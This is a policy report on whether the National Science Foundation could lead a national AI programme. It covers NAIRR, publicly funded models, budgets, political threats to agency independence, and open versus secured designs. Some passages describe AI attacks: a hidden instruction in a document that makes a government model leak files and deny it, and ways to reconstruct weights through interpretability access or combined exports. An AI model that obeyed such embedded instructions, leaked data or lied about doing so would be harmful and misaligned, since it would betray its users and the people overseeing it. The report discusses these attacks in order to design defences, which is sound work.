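Open release was workable here mainly because a human reference genome was hard to misuse. Sequencing was also easy to divide among centres and to check against the project's target of no more than one error in 10,000 letters. A free public database was ready to take the results. And a few funders paid for nearly all the work, so a centre that broke the rules risked losing its main source of income.

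Safety findings about AI have some of these features. Many groups can share the work, and others can often repeat a test. A funder could reasonably require grantees to publish them within days, except for faults that someone needs to fix first. Frontier weights are different because anyone who downloads them can immediately use them to cause harm. An open frontier programme would also help its competitors, as the genome project helped Celera, but those competitors might use the help to build dangerous systems with fewer precautions.

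The genome project also offers a model for funding a programme's critics. NIH set aside 3%, and later 5%, of its genome budget for research on ethical, legal and social questions. This gave a new field steady funding for decades, although some of its members complained that they had little influence on policy. A national AI effort could likewise reserve a fixed share of its budget for safety research, but the researchers would need some power over the programme to make it act on their warnings.

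### What NAIRR provides

NSF contributes to AI infrastructure mainly through NAIRR, which provides access to resources such as university supercomputers, commercial cloud computing and training. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, reports that NAIRR's pilot served about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states over two and a half years. The programme's aims include better AI interpretability, security and trust, so safety research fits within it.

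More than 25 companies and non-profits take part, according to NSF. Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* lists Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft among them. When the pilot opened, Nvidia pledged computing and software worth $30 million, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in access to its models for research on safety, evaluation and social effects. These contributions help, but the companies value them at their own prices and can decline to renew them.

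The $35 million award for the new operations centre comes to $7 million a year. The San Diego and Texas supercomputing centres will use it to build a single website for applications, train and support users, and coordinate the organizations that supply computing and data. The award pays for the administration needed to share existing computers, not for a large new one. This is useful experience for an agency that wants to spread AI research widely, but it does little to prepare one for training a frontier model.

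### AI models built with public money

Publicly funded groups have trained large language models, however, and have published far more about them than companies usually do.

BLOOM was the first major attempt. The company Hugging Face coordinated more than a thousand researchers, who trained the model on a French public supercomputer in 2022. Two Swiss public technical universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built Apertus with the country's national supercomputing centre and released it in September 2025.

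In the United States, NSF is paying $75 million over five years and Nvidia is contributing $77 million to OMAI, a project at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle. GAO describes the project's goal as a fully open set of advanced models for American scientists. Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025, three months after the award, so it had probably done much of the work beforehand.

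The table shows the estimated computing needed to train the largest version of each model. The estimates use a common rule of thumb of six operations per weight for each word fragment in the training data.

| Model | Weights | Training data, in word fragments | Operations | Approximate cost of computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (July 2022) | 176 billion | 366 billion | 4 × 10^23 | €3 million |
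| Apertus (September 2025) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6 × 10^24 | $12 million |
| Olmo 3 (November 2025) | 32 billion | 6 trillion | 1 × 10^24 | $2.75 million |

The costs leave out salaries and most failed experiments. Ai2 calculated its figure from a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The Apertus figure applies the same price to about six million chip-hours, so it is a rough estimate of the run's commercial cost.

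All three groups published their weights and code. BLOOM's licence prohibited certain harmful uses, though its developers had no practical way to stop someone who ignored it. The Apertus team documented its training data and removed material from websites whose owners had opted out of AI collection. Ai2 published the most, including its training data and copies of the model saved at different stages of training. Researchers can use these to find out when the model developed an unwanted behaviour and which data might have caused it, something outsiders can rarely do with a company's model.

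But all three models were well behind the frontier when they came out. In a large Stanford comparison in late 2022, BLOOM scored far below OpenAI's best model. In its team's own tests, the basic version of Apertus performed about as well as a Meta model of the same size that was more than a year old. Ai2 compared Olmo 3 mainly with other open models of similar size, and released it the same week Google released the much more capable Gemini 3.

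The gap in computing also grew. Google's PaLM took about six times as much computing to train as BLOOM, which came out three months later. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, roughly 80 times as many as Apertus and more than 400 times as many as Olmo 3. Ai2 chose to make Olmo 3 fairly small so that other researchers could afford to run it. Even so, publicly funded developers were much closer to the frontier in 2022 than in 2025.

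This is a serious limitation for safety research. An open model is excellent for studying how training shapes behaviour, and many of the lessons may apply to larger models. But none of these models could have found the attack on HAWK, for example, so nobody could use them to learn how a model with that ability behaves.

### How far apart the budgets are

Congress gave NSF $8.75 billion for 2026. *Fortune* reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. NSF's whole budget is about 1.2% of the four companies' combined plans, which total up to about $740 billion.

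NSF also has to pay for astronomy, Antarctic stations and all the other research it supports. It requested $655 million for AI research in 2027, about what the companies spend in eight hours. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026) estimates all federal research and development funding at $192.2 billion for 2025, about a quarter of the companies' total.

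The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap in AI spending. The companies' figures include warehouses and ordinary cloud services, and much of the computing they buy is for serving customers rather than training models. Safety grants also fund work that needs far less capital than a data centre. But capital spending would be the right comparison for an agency that wanted to build frontier models itself.

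NSF's newest supercomputer, Horizon, is part of a $457.4 million computing facility led by the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC). TACC's *Opening The Future of Science* (2026) reported in July that Horizon's 4,000 advanced Nvidia AI chips were running, with thousands of ordinary processors to follow in late 2026 or early 2027. UT Austin (2025) says it has more AI computing power than any other university.

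If each of Horizon's AI chips performed 10^15 useful operations a second, about 40% of its rated speed, the machine could repeat the Apertus training run in less than three weeks. A run the size of Grok 4's would take about four years, even if Horizon did nothing else. Grok 4 was more than a year old when Horizon was preparing for its first users.

### What extra money would not buy quickly

Supporters of having a science agency lead can reply that Congress could give NSF many times its present budget if it decided that AI was as important as reaching the Moon. NASA's annual budget rose more than tenfold between 1960 and 1966, and the agency landed astronauts on the Moon in 1969.

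The Apollo comparison only partly supports this reply. When NASA opened in 1958, it took over an existing aeronautics agency with about 8,000 employees and several laboratories, and it soon acquired the army's best rocket engineers. Congress was adding money to an organization that already knew how to build things. NSF would have to find a contractor first, and its experience with NEON Inc. shows the danger of creating a new organization for a very large job.

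NSF would also need more staff. Its account for staff and managing awards fell from $448 million in 2025 to $355 million in 2026, according to the House Science Committee. The law lets NSF pay technical staff outside the normal civil service scale and borrow experts from industry for limited periods. But AI companies have offered some researchers packages worth tens of millions of dollars, which no agency could match for long without public controversy. Some engineers would accept lower pay to work on a national project, as they did during Apollo, though probably not if they expected Congress to cancel it.

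In 2025 Congress provided $234 million for NSF's large construction projects as emergency spending, but the administration did not give the second approval that such money needs. NSF had to use leftover funds from earlier years, and GAO found that the uncertainty delayed major purchases for the Texas computing facility. A frontier AI programme could not stop buying chips for a year and expect to catch up. A single large payment can also cause problems. When NSF received extra money in 2023, it started one project early, which then used up funds that later projects needed.

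Electricity is another obstacle. Horizon's new data centre can draw 15 to 20 megawatts, according to TACC. The site that OpenAI and its partners planned in Abilene, Texas, was to use about 1,200 megawatts, at least 60 times as much. A government project at that scale would need land, power stations or grid connections, and large orders from a few chip suppliers. The government could use the law to put its orders ahead of companies' orders, as the US-China commission proposed in 2024, but this would take chips and equipment from data centres already under construction. NSF does not have this power, so it would need help from the Pentagon or another department.

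NSF's procedures would also have to change. GAO notes that NSF's major projects can take a decade to go from idea to construction, because they go through several design reviews and need approval from NSF's board. Medium-sized projects such as OMAI move faster but are capped at $100 million. AI companies can build much faster. In 2024 xAI built a data centre with 100,000 AI chips in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days by its own account, although residents and environmental groups objected to the gas turbines that powered it. A public agency should not copy everything about that project, but even a careful version would be far faster than NSF's normal process.

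The quickest way for NSF to lead a frontier project would therefore be to hire a company that already has the chips, power and engineers. The law allows this, and NSFNET was a successful partnership of the same general kind. But the contractor would understand the technology much better than the NSF staff supervising it. NSF would need its own experts inside the project, with the authority to see the training data and test results and to stop a run. At NEON, NSF's supervisors were too inexperienced and too slow to intervene, which led to an $86 million overrun. The same mistake with a frontier model could let a dangerous system go into use.

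## Whether the agencies are independent enough to act as a check

Authority to stop a training run is of little use if the President can dismiss anyone who exercises it. Supporters of having a science agency lead a national AI effort rarely spell out that their case depends on the agency being able to say no to the government, without which review and openness are no restraint. The agency might have to turn down a contractor the White House favours, publish a test that embarrasses the government's own model, or halt a run that the President has promised to finish.

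An agency's ability to act as a check depends on who can overrule it or remove its leaders, who controls its money, who picks its senior staff, and who chooses its awards. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, is well protected on most of these counts. It earns its own income, and its governors serve 14-year terms that the President can cut short only for cause. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) has no such protection. Its director can object in private, but the office cannot act as a check on the President it advises. The National Science Foundation (NSF) is a more plausible candidate.

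### The law and the National Science Board

Congress established NSF as "an independent agency" within the executive branch (*42 USC 1861*). It is independent in that it belongs to no cabinet department, but the President can remove its director at any time. Its limited distance from the President came mainly from the National Science Board, a part-time body of outside experts. The President appoints the board's 24 ordinary members to staggered six-year terms, so replacing them all would normally take years. According to NSF, the board approves the agency's budget submission and its major new programmes and awards, so a large AI programme would ordinarily have needed the board's consent.

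On 24 April 2026 Trump dismissed all 22 serving members of the board that oversees the National Science Foundation. CBS News' *Trump administration fires independent board overseeing National Science Foundation* (2026) quotes the email informing them that their positions were "terminated, effective immediately". The White House later cited *United States v. Arthrex*, a 2021 Supreme Court ruling that limits the powers of officials whom the Senate has not confirmed. Congress had dropped Senate confirmation for board members in 2012.

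This explanation is weak. In The California Tech's *All 22 National Science Board Members Removed* (2026), the constitutional scholar H. Jefferson Powell notes that if the ruling applies to the board, firing its members doesn't solve the problem, because any replacements would hold the same powers and would also lack Senate confirmation. Representative Brian Babin, the Republican who chairs the House Science Committee, offered a simpler defence, saying that every president expects advisers to serve in line with the priorities of the White House and Congress.

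The board had been losing influence for some time. Victor McCrary, its former chair, said NSF's leaders had been told not to share the agency's spending plans with the board. Several members traced the instruction to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees agencies' spending. The board was preparing a report that covered the growing gap between American and Chinese research funding at the time of the dismissals. Nobody has shown that the report prompted them, but it is hard for members to publish unwelcome findings when they can lose their posts overnight.

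About 1,500 members and supporters of the National Academies, including 37 Nobel laureates, signed a letter protesting Trump's removal of the National Science Foundation's board (Scientific American, *National Academies experts denounce Trump's NSF board purge*). But the board's seats were still empty in September (Widder, 2026, *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation*).

### Directors and staff

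Brian Stone has run NSF as acting director since April 2025. In March 2026 Trump formally nominated Jim O'Neill as director. O'Neill, an investor and former health official, would be the first director with no background in science or engineering. Bill Cassidy, the Republican chair of the Senate health committee, scheduled a vote for 18 November without holding a hearing, then opposed O'Neill and cancelled the vote. AIP's *The Week of Nov 23, 2026* (2026) reports that Cassidy objected because O'Neill, as acting head of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), had not countered what Cassidy called "irresponsible decisions and statements" by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr.

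Cassidy, a senator from the President's own party, blocked a nominee for failing to stand up to a superior. Willingness to stand up to superiors is the quality a check on government most needs. Cassidy was unusually free to block the nominee because he had already lost his primary to an opponent Trump backed (Quinn, 2026, *NSF May Finally Get a Director. Will Anything Change?*).

Blocking O'Neill still left NSF without a confirmed director. Stone plans to leave at the end of December. According to a staff memo seen by Zhang (2026, *NSF Acting Director, Chief of Staff to Exit*), NSF's leaders will be "working closely with the White House" to find another acting director if the Senate has not confirmed O'Neill by 1 January. Democrats take control of Congress two days later, and in late November the White House still seemed to support O'Neill. A long stalemate would suit a president who wanted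 control of NSF, because an acting director does not need the Senate's approval.

NSF has also lost many of the people who would have to supervise an AI programme. In a letter to Cassidy, House Science Committee Democrats (2026) put the staff reduction at 35%. NSF said in February 2026 that it planned to hire again, but new programme officers will take time to learn the job, and staff who saw colleagues lose their jobs have a reason to avoid arguments with the White House.

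### Money

Congress has protected NSF's budget much better than it has protected the agency's board. In January 2026 it rejected a proposed 57% cut and kept funding close to the previous level. Widder, who has spent a career advocating for NSF, concludes that the agency's standing in the executive branch collapsed while the appropriations committees, which write the spending bills, kept defending it.

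In its 2027 request, the White House again asked for a 55% cut to NSF and the closure of its social science directorate, according to AERA's *President Trump Dismisses Members of the National Science Board* (2026). Widder reports that the request would reduce the share of proposals NSF funds from 19% to 7%. If NSF received as many proposals as in 2025, it would make about 3,000 awards instead of 8,377. A researcher who applied three times would have a 20% chance of winning at least one award instead of 47%, assuming each attempt is independent. Congress has not agreed to this request either, and a stopgap law keeps NSF at its 2026 level until 11 December.

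Congress sets the total budget, but the executive branch has a lot of control over how and when the money is spent. NSF has ended more than 1,700 grants since January 2025, and in 2026 it was slow to award the money it had. In September, House Science Committee Democrats accused the agency of planning to move funds from programmes Congress had approved to "White House pet projects" (*Ranking Member Lofgren Condemns Radical Changes to NSF Initiatives*, 2026). Stone had described the changes as consistent with the White House's science plan. Congress could therefore fund a programme to test AI models and find a year later that NSF had made few awards or had spent the money on something else.

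Courts have reversed some of NSF's actions. In 2025 one judge struck down its 15% cap on the overhead costs that universities can charge to grants, and another ordered it to restore about 300 suspended grants at the University of California, Los Angeles. But that August the Supreme Court ruled 5–4, in a case about NIH, that researchers seeking money from cancelled grants generally had to go to a separate court for claims against the government. Recovering money that way is slow, which is a problem for studies of current AI models.

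### Who chooses the awards

Trump's executive order of 7 August 2025, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking*, changed who can overrule NSF's reviewers and on what grounds. It directed agencies to have senior political appointees review funding announcements and awards, using their own judgment instead of routinely deferring to reviewers. Awards must, where relevant, advance the President's policy priorities. The order also called for grant terms that would let agencies end a grant that no longer served those priorities.

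In May 2026 the budget office proposed making much of this a regulation for all federal grants. *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* (van Deelen, 2026) reports that the proposal would give political appointees approval power over awards and let agencies end active grants at any time if their priorities changed. It would also limit the use of grants to pay publication fees, which would directly affect open research. The proposal drew more than 340,000 public comments.

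Congress then blocked the rule in the stopgap law that funds the government. The Senate passed the law 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48 (Nonprofit Brief, *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law*, 2026), so it had wide Republican support. But the block ends on 11 December. In early December, none of the proposed funding bills would have extended it, according to the advocacy page *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science*.

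NSF had drafted new grant conditions to match the budget office's proposal, but in November it removed the provisions that rested solely on that proposal, according to AIBS's *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*. The change was limited because the August 2025 order remains in force, so political appointees still have a part in NSF's awards. Other agencies have gone ahead with pieces of the rule, including political review before an award, as Ngun (2026) describes in *Protecting Research in the Final Stretch of 2026*.

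The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for more work on understanding and controlling AI systems, so the administration is not hostile to AI safety research as such. But a topic could fall out of favour partway through a project. In April 2025 NSF announced that it would no longer support research meant to combat misinformation if the results could be used to restrict free speech. A study of how well chatbots persuade people of false claims could easily look like such research.

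If a university team wants to test whether a model the government uses can deceive its examiners, an appointee could drop the topic from a funding announcement, turn down the proposal, or end the grant when early results looked bad. Once the team has a result, though, the government has much less power over it. Under Directive 189, NSF cannot stop the team from publishing unclassified work, and the researchers and their reviewers work for universities, not for the President. An effort led by science agencies is most independent at this stage, and little of that independence comes from the agencies' leaders. The protection is incomplete because most research universities depend on federal money and may not want a fight over one paper.

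### The case for political control

The administration's argument deserves more consideration than most scientists give it. Taxpayers fund NSF, and they can vote out a president but not a review panel. Gennady Samorodnitsky, a Cornell professor quoted by The California Tech, argued that because the government provides the money, it should decide how best to serve society. The August 2025 order also cited NIH's funding of the laboratory in Wuhan, which career officials had in fact overseen poorly.

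There is also some evidence that panels favour safe ideas. In a 2016 study by Kevin Boudreau and colleagues, 142 researchers scored 15 medical proposals and tended to give the more novel ones lower scores. The 2025 order directed agencies to spread grants beyond a select group of "repeat players". Stone has said some promising ideas may be "too divisive for committee consensus".

These are good reasons for elected officials to decide how much to spend on AI and which problems matter most. They are much weaker reasons to let appointees choose which proposals to fund. An official with no training in the field may be no better than a panel at spotting a neglected idea, and if panels are too timid, an agency can let a single reviewer rescue a proposal without involving politics. The reasons do not justify letting appointees judge evidence about the government's own AI programme, because voters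 cannot hold a president responsible for a dangerous model if the president's appointees can end the study that would have revealed the danger.

### Whether a defence or intelligence agency would be more independent

The Pentagon's funding would be harder to cut, because its budget is roughly a hundred times NSF's and its bases and contractors give it political support in nearly every congressional district. It can also house strong internal checks, as the Navy's reactor programme shows. It has outside advisers too. *DAF Names 14 Scientific Advisory Board Members* (Smith, 2026) reports that the department in charge of the Air Force and Space Force appointed a new group in July 2026.

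But the President has at least as much power over the people in charge. In April 2025 Trump dismissed General Timothy Haugh, the head of the National Security Agency, without publicly explaining why. The next month Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, removed the two leaders of the National Intelligence Council, soon after the council contradicted the administration's claims about links between Venezuela's government and a criminal gang. Gabbard's office said it was removing politics from intelligence, while critics called the removals punishment for an unwelcome finding.

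The appointment of an intelligence director has been no steadier than appointments at NSF. In June 2026 Trump kept Jay Clayton, his nominee for the post, from attending his confirmation hearing. Axios' *Trump's DNI pick hearing scuttled over voting law spat* (2026) connects this to the President's campaign for a voting bill. Nextgov's *Intelligence director hearing cancelled as Trump pushes for controversial voter bill* (2026) reports that this left Bill Pulte to take over as acting director. Clayton later got the job and now chairs the AI task force.

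A defence or intelligence agency leading the effort would therefore probably be a weaker check on the White House, mainly because of secrecy. A professor who loses an NSF grant can tell the press immediately, but if a classified AI programme overruled its safety reviewers, outsiders might not find out for decades. The public first heard of the Venezuela assessment through press leaks, and the government released the text only after a freedom of information request.

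### Laws that would make a difference

The obvious way to make an agency more independent is to let the President remove its leaders only for cause, but the Supreme Court made that much harder in June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the court struck down this protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission. The decision probably also applies to other commissions that exercise executive power, which the court took to include issuing binding rules for private parties, judging cases against them and suing them. In a separate case, the court upheld the protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the bank's distinct history.

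Giving an AI agency more power over companies would make it easier for the President to fire the agency's members. A board that could order a company to stop training a model would almost certainly be exercising executive power, so the President could fire its members at will. Members of a board that only advises and awards grants might still be protected, though no court has settled that.

Congress has other tools, several of which the Congressional Research Service lists.

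| Protection | What it could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Senate confirmation of board members | Let the Senate reject replacements; answer the White House's stated objection to the National Science Board | Does not prevent dismissals |
| A quorum, or minimum number of members present, for major decisions | Stop an emptied board from approving anything | Can also stop useful work |
| A ban on ending grants except for misconduct or poor performance | Protect critics while they do the research | Needs a court that can act quickly |
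| A right to publish unless an official classifies the result by a deadline | Make suppression a formal act with a name attached | Does not help researchers who never got funding |
| A fixed share of the budget for outside safety research | Keep critics funded when they are unpopular | The executive can still spend slowly |

A quorum rule works best where doing nothing is the safe option. If the law barred a government laboratory from training a frontier model without a board's approval, firing the board would halt the training. But if safety grants needed the same approval, a president could shut down the research by leaving seats empty. For test results, the safer default is to publish them unless the government acts to keep them secret.

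Procedural rules can work, but only if breaking them has consequences. In March 2026 a federal judge suspended appointments to the CDC's vaccine panel because Kennedy had not followed proper procedure, as NTD's *National Science Board Members Removed, Says Top Democrat* notes. In January 2025 Trump fired about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the required 30 days' notice. Another judge found the dismissals unlawful but declined to reinstate anyone, partly because Trump could give notice and fire them again.

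Congress could also put some of the money where no single official controls it. Since 1980 the Health Effects Institute, a non-profit, has studied air pollution with funding from both the Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry, under a board that neither controls. A similar institute for AI, funded by the government and the AI companies, could test models and publish the results without either's permission. It would still depend on both for funding, and the companies would have to give it access to their models.

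## Dividing the work between open science and a secured programme

An institute like that would test AI models without building any. A science agency could play a similar part in a national effort, leading the work that gains most from openness and leaving the rest to a secured programme run by another body. The four designs below differ mainly in how much access outside researchers have to the government's own frontier model (the "national model").

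| Design | What is open | What is closed | Who sets the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open safety research beside closed model-building | Safety findings, methods and tools | The national model and how it was built | The model's builder |
| Tiered access | Results, after a check | Weights and sensitive data | The host of the model |
| Joint laboratory, or "CERN for AI" | Nearly everything if it pools computing; little if it builds frontier models | Weights and company secrets | The member governments |
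| Centralised project with outside review | Edited reports and some work outside the secure site | Almost everything else | Officials who can classify information |

### Open safety research beside closed model-building

In the simplest design, NSF funds safety research at universities while a company or another department builds frontier models in private. This is close to the present arrangement, so NSF's record is direct evidence of how it would work.

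In February 2023 NSF invited proposals for research on making machine-learning systems safe in settings such as healthcare and transport. According to NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), the agency planned to spend $20 million over two years on about 18 awards of up to $1.5 million each. Open Philanthropy, a private funder concerned with the risks of advanced AI, recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme. That October NSF announced the first 11 projects, worth $10.9 million.

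Applicants to the NSF programme had to state exactly what safety meant for their system and support their safety claims with mathematics or rigorous experiments. That is easier for a power grid than for a chatbot, and most of the 11 projects concerned robots, vehicles and other control systems. Only two dealt mainly with AI that generates text or other sequences. NSF also excluded research on defending systems against adversaries, so a team studying how attackers get round a model's safeguards would have needed other funding. The longest grants can run until about autumn 2027, so it is too early to judge the programme by its results.

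NSF invests over $700 million a year in AI, according to *Super Intelligence*, a web page on its AI work. The first round of safety grants comes to less than 1.6% of one year's total, although NSF pays for some safety research in other ways.

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a service for studying what happens inside large AI models. NSF gave Northeastern University $9 million in May 2024 to build it. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) explains the need for it with a survey of 184 papers on the internal workings of AI models. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on a multiple-choice test where guessing gets 25%. Much better open-weight models existed, but few academics had the equipment to study them. Loading a model with 530 billion weights takes about a terabyte of memory, spread over many chips.

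The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) keeps large open-weight models loaded on a university supercomputer in Illinois. NDIF says researchers with a US affiliation or collaborator can use them for free. They can read the numbers passing between a model's layers, change them and see the effect on its output. In one demonstration, switching on three internal units in a small Llama model makes it write "lie" instead of "truth".

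In its developers' tests, NDIF almost eliminated the wait for a model to load, and experiments on models with three billion or more weights ran faster than on a researcher's own computing allocation. *eDIF* (2025) describes a European service built on the same design. NDIF is therefore a technical success, but faster experiments do not show that it has made any frontier model safer.

NSF's newest safety programme is a joint effort with the defence research agency DARPA and the Commerce Department's AI centre, according to NSF's *AI Forge*. The programme covers interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model), control (keeping a model from doing harm even if it tries to) and robustness against attack. DARPA (2026) calls this research "unique to national security needs", though much of it would matter just as much to a hospital. DARPA says the research challenges came from a workshop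 with eight frontier AI companies.

The results may still be fairly open. EverGlade's *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Initiative* reports that participants should expect to share their intellectual property with one another, preferably under open-source licences. But AI Forge has produced little so far. NSF planned to launch it in summer 2026, and GovSignals' *About AI Forge* lists 129 participating institutions but no open challenges, active projects or published outcomes.

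This design would fail if the open researchers spent their time on models too different from the national one, which is already a weakness of research on publicly funded models. NDIF does not solve the problem, because it has no access to closed models such as Claude. The design would fail if the closed programme simply withheld its model, even if it suppressed nothing.

### Tiered access

Tiered access would let vetted outsiders study the national model itself while it stayed on the host's machines. At the lowest tier, a researcher could only send questions and read the answers. A second tier would let the researcher study the model with its safeguards switched off. A third would allow experiments on the model's internal workings. At the highest tier, a few people would work with the weights at the secure site.

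NDIF already offers something like the third tier for open models. A researcher writes an experiment on an ordinary computer. Software called NNsight turns it into a set of operations to perform at chosen points inside the model and sends them to the supercomputer, which runs them alongside other people's experiments and returns only the values the researcher asked to save. Anthropic's earlier internal tool, Garçon, let researchers run any code, so sharing one running copy of a model was unsafe. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that companies could offer access like NDIF's while keeping their weights secret, and encourage companies to do so.

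The host would have to check what data leaves its facility, because someone who can experiment on a model's internals can work out its weights. Much of a language model consists of multiplying a list of numbers *x* by a table of weights *W* to get *y* = *Wx*. If a researcher sets the first number in *x* to 1 and the rest to 0, *y* is the first column of *W*. In a layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs, repeating this for each input reveals all 100 million weights in 10,000 experiments.

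Someone stealing a model's weights has to export roughly as much data as the weights contain. Suppose the model takes up two terabytes and each account can export one gigabyte a day. One account would need 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, but 100 accounts used together would need only 20. The host would therefore need to limit total exports as well as each user's.

NAIRR's secure branch is meant to protect data. The task force that planned NAIRR proposed an open zone, run like an ordinary academic computing centre, and one or more secure zones for legally protected data such as health records. When the pilot began in 2024, NIH and the Energy Department took charge of NAIRR Secure, the part for research that needs privacy and security protections. NAIRR Secure is a useful start, but protecting a frontier model from a foreign intelligence service is a different job from keeping patients'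 records private, and would require the higher security levels that RAND describes.

The task force also recommended the "five safes", a checklist that statistical agencies use. The host asks whether the project is appropriate, whether the researchers are trustworthy, whether the setting prevents copying, whether the data still identify anyone, and whether the results reveal confidential information. The US Census Bureau has long worked in roughly this way. Approved researchers swear to protect confidentiality for life, analyse the data on the bureau's systems, and take results away only after staff have checked them. Disclosing confidential data can be punished by up to five years in prison.

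The Census Bureau has little reason to object to what an economist concludes from its data, but the host of a national AI model might object strongly to a researcher's findings and could use the final check to hold up an embarrassing paper. To prevent this, the access agreement could limit the check to whether a paper reveals model weights or a working attack, set a deadline for it, and let NSF settle disputes. NSF's reviewers could also choose which researchers get access. Tiered access would still fail if the host offered outsiders only last year's model, so the agreement should cover each new version before the government starts using it.

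### A "CERN for AI"

Twelve European countries founded CERN in the 1950s to do physics that none of them could easily afford alone. Its convention rules out work for military purposes. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues list a joint AI project among the ways governments could steer the use of computing, although they disagree among themselves about which are desirable. People use the phrase "CERN for AI" for at least three quite different projects.

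In the least contentious version, member countries pool computing by buying machines together, and researchers apply to use them, much as they do with NAIRR. The European Commission started a pilot of this kind, RAISE, in November 2025. Nearly everything could be open, because nobody has to build a dangerous model. If it fails, the likely reason is one familiar from other joint projects, that each government wants the machines and jobs at home and the money is spread too thinly to buy anything large.

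NSF could plausibly lead the American share of such a project, but would not automatically. The United States contributed $531 million to the construction of the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's biggest accelerator. NSF paid $81 million of that and the Energy Department paid the rest.

A second version would do only safety research. It would have its own engineers and computing, and would get access to models through agreements with the companies. It would publish its safety findings but keep the companies' secrets confidential. Rendall and colleagues urge the United States to pursue co-operative as well as unilateral work on AI safety, and a laboratory like this is one way to do it. It could recruit people who would never work for an AI company, but it might also draw safety researchers away from the companies, where they can influence a model while it is being built. Joint appointments would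 help. The greater danger is that companies refuse access, or offer so little that the laboratory has nothing important to study.

The third version would build frontier models. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership of the United States, its allies and the leading Western companies, mainly because of the cost. A frontier training run in 2030 might need tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people uses.

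Belfield also explains why CERN is a poor model for this version. Rival countries can work together at CERN because its physics has little military use, which is not true of frontier AI. A closer comparison is the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with allies. Those allies received technology and contracts partly according to what they paid. The programme became notorious for delays and cost overruns.

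Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five, including legitimacy and safety, second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are one researcher's judgments, and feasibility deserves more weight than the other six qualities because an infeasible project delivers none of them. An AI project that resembled the F-35 fighter programme would also leave a science agency with very little to lead, because defence and intelligence officials would insist on setting the rules.

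### A centralised project with outside review

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers what the government should do if it takes direct control of frontier AI development. The paper takes no position on whether the government should do this. It draws on interviews with specialists in AI safety and governance.

The central proposal is a civilian-led board of technical experts with legal power over the project. Before each major step, such as starting a large training run or using a new model inside the project, the builders would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptably low. They could proceed only if a supermajority of the board agreed.

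Hastings-Woodhouse models appointments to an AI board on those of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites. That board has up to five members, no more than three of them from one party. The Senate must confirm them, and the National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of suitable candidates. The department must respond to the safety board's recommendations but can reject them. An AI board would need binding powers closer to those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

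Under the board, one team would audit the project's safety work and another would estimate its risks. Staff who disagreed with a safety decision could take it to a panel outside their chain of command, and a representative could argue the case to keep them anonymous. Hastings-Woodhouse would also put one team outside the secure core, perhaps at an Energy Department laboratory, to develop ways to check whether countries were complying with an AI treaty. The team's staff would need less strict clearances and could work with foreign researchers.

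A science agency's clearest role would be in that outer team. It could also help nominate the board, but it would not lead the effort in either role. Most of the review would be independent of the project's managers but hidden from the public, who would see little more than inspectors' reports with the secrets removed.

The board's independence is the weakest part of the design. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and a Supreme Court ruling a year later made such dismissals easier to defend. Another problem, which Hastings-Woodhouse accepts, is that nobody may know how to write a convincing safety case for much more capable models. The project would then have to pause. A president who believed China was about to overtake the United States would be under great pressure to replace the board rather than pause.

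### A university team finds a dangerous flaw

Suppose government departments use the national model to sort and summarise documents. A university team discovers that a hidden instruction in an ordinary document can make the model send files to an outsider and then deny it.

If open research simply runs beside a closed programme, the team will probably find the flaw in an open-weight model and can only suspect that the national model shares it. The team can warn the builder, but the builder has no duty to test the model or reply. The team may publish whenever it likes, since Directive 189 prevents NSF from stopping unclassified work. Only the builder, or the officials who use the model or oversee the builder, can order a fix; NSF cannot.

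With tiered access, the team can confirm the flaw in the real model. The host also learns of the flaw, perhaps before the team has finished, because its logs record the experiments. Publication depends on the access agreement, and if that allows a delay for repairs, the university may lose the export-law exemption for fundamental research. The host can repair the model, but NSF can at most withdraw from the arrangement or complain to Congress.

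A joint laboratory's ability to deal with the flaw depends on how it is set up. If its members only share computers, the team is in much the same position as it would be with an NSF grant. A safety laboratory could confirm the flaw and warn the builder, but it might also have to tell every member government, including some whose spies would like to exploit the flaw. If the laboratory built the model, its director could order a repair, but any member running its own copy would have to install the repaired version, and its files would stay exposed until it did.

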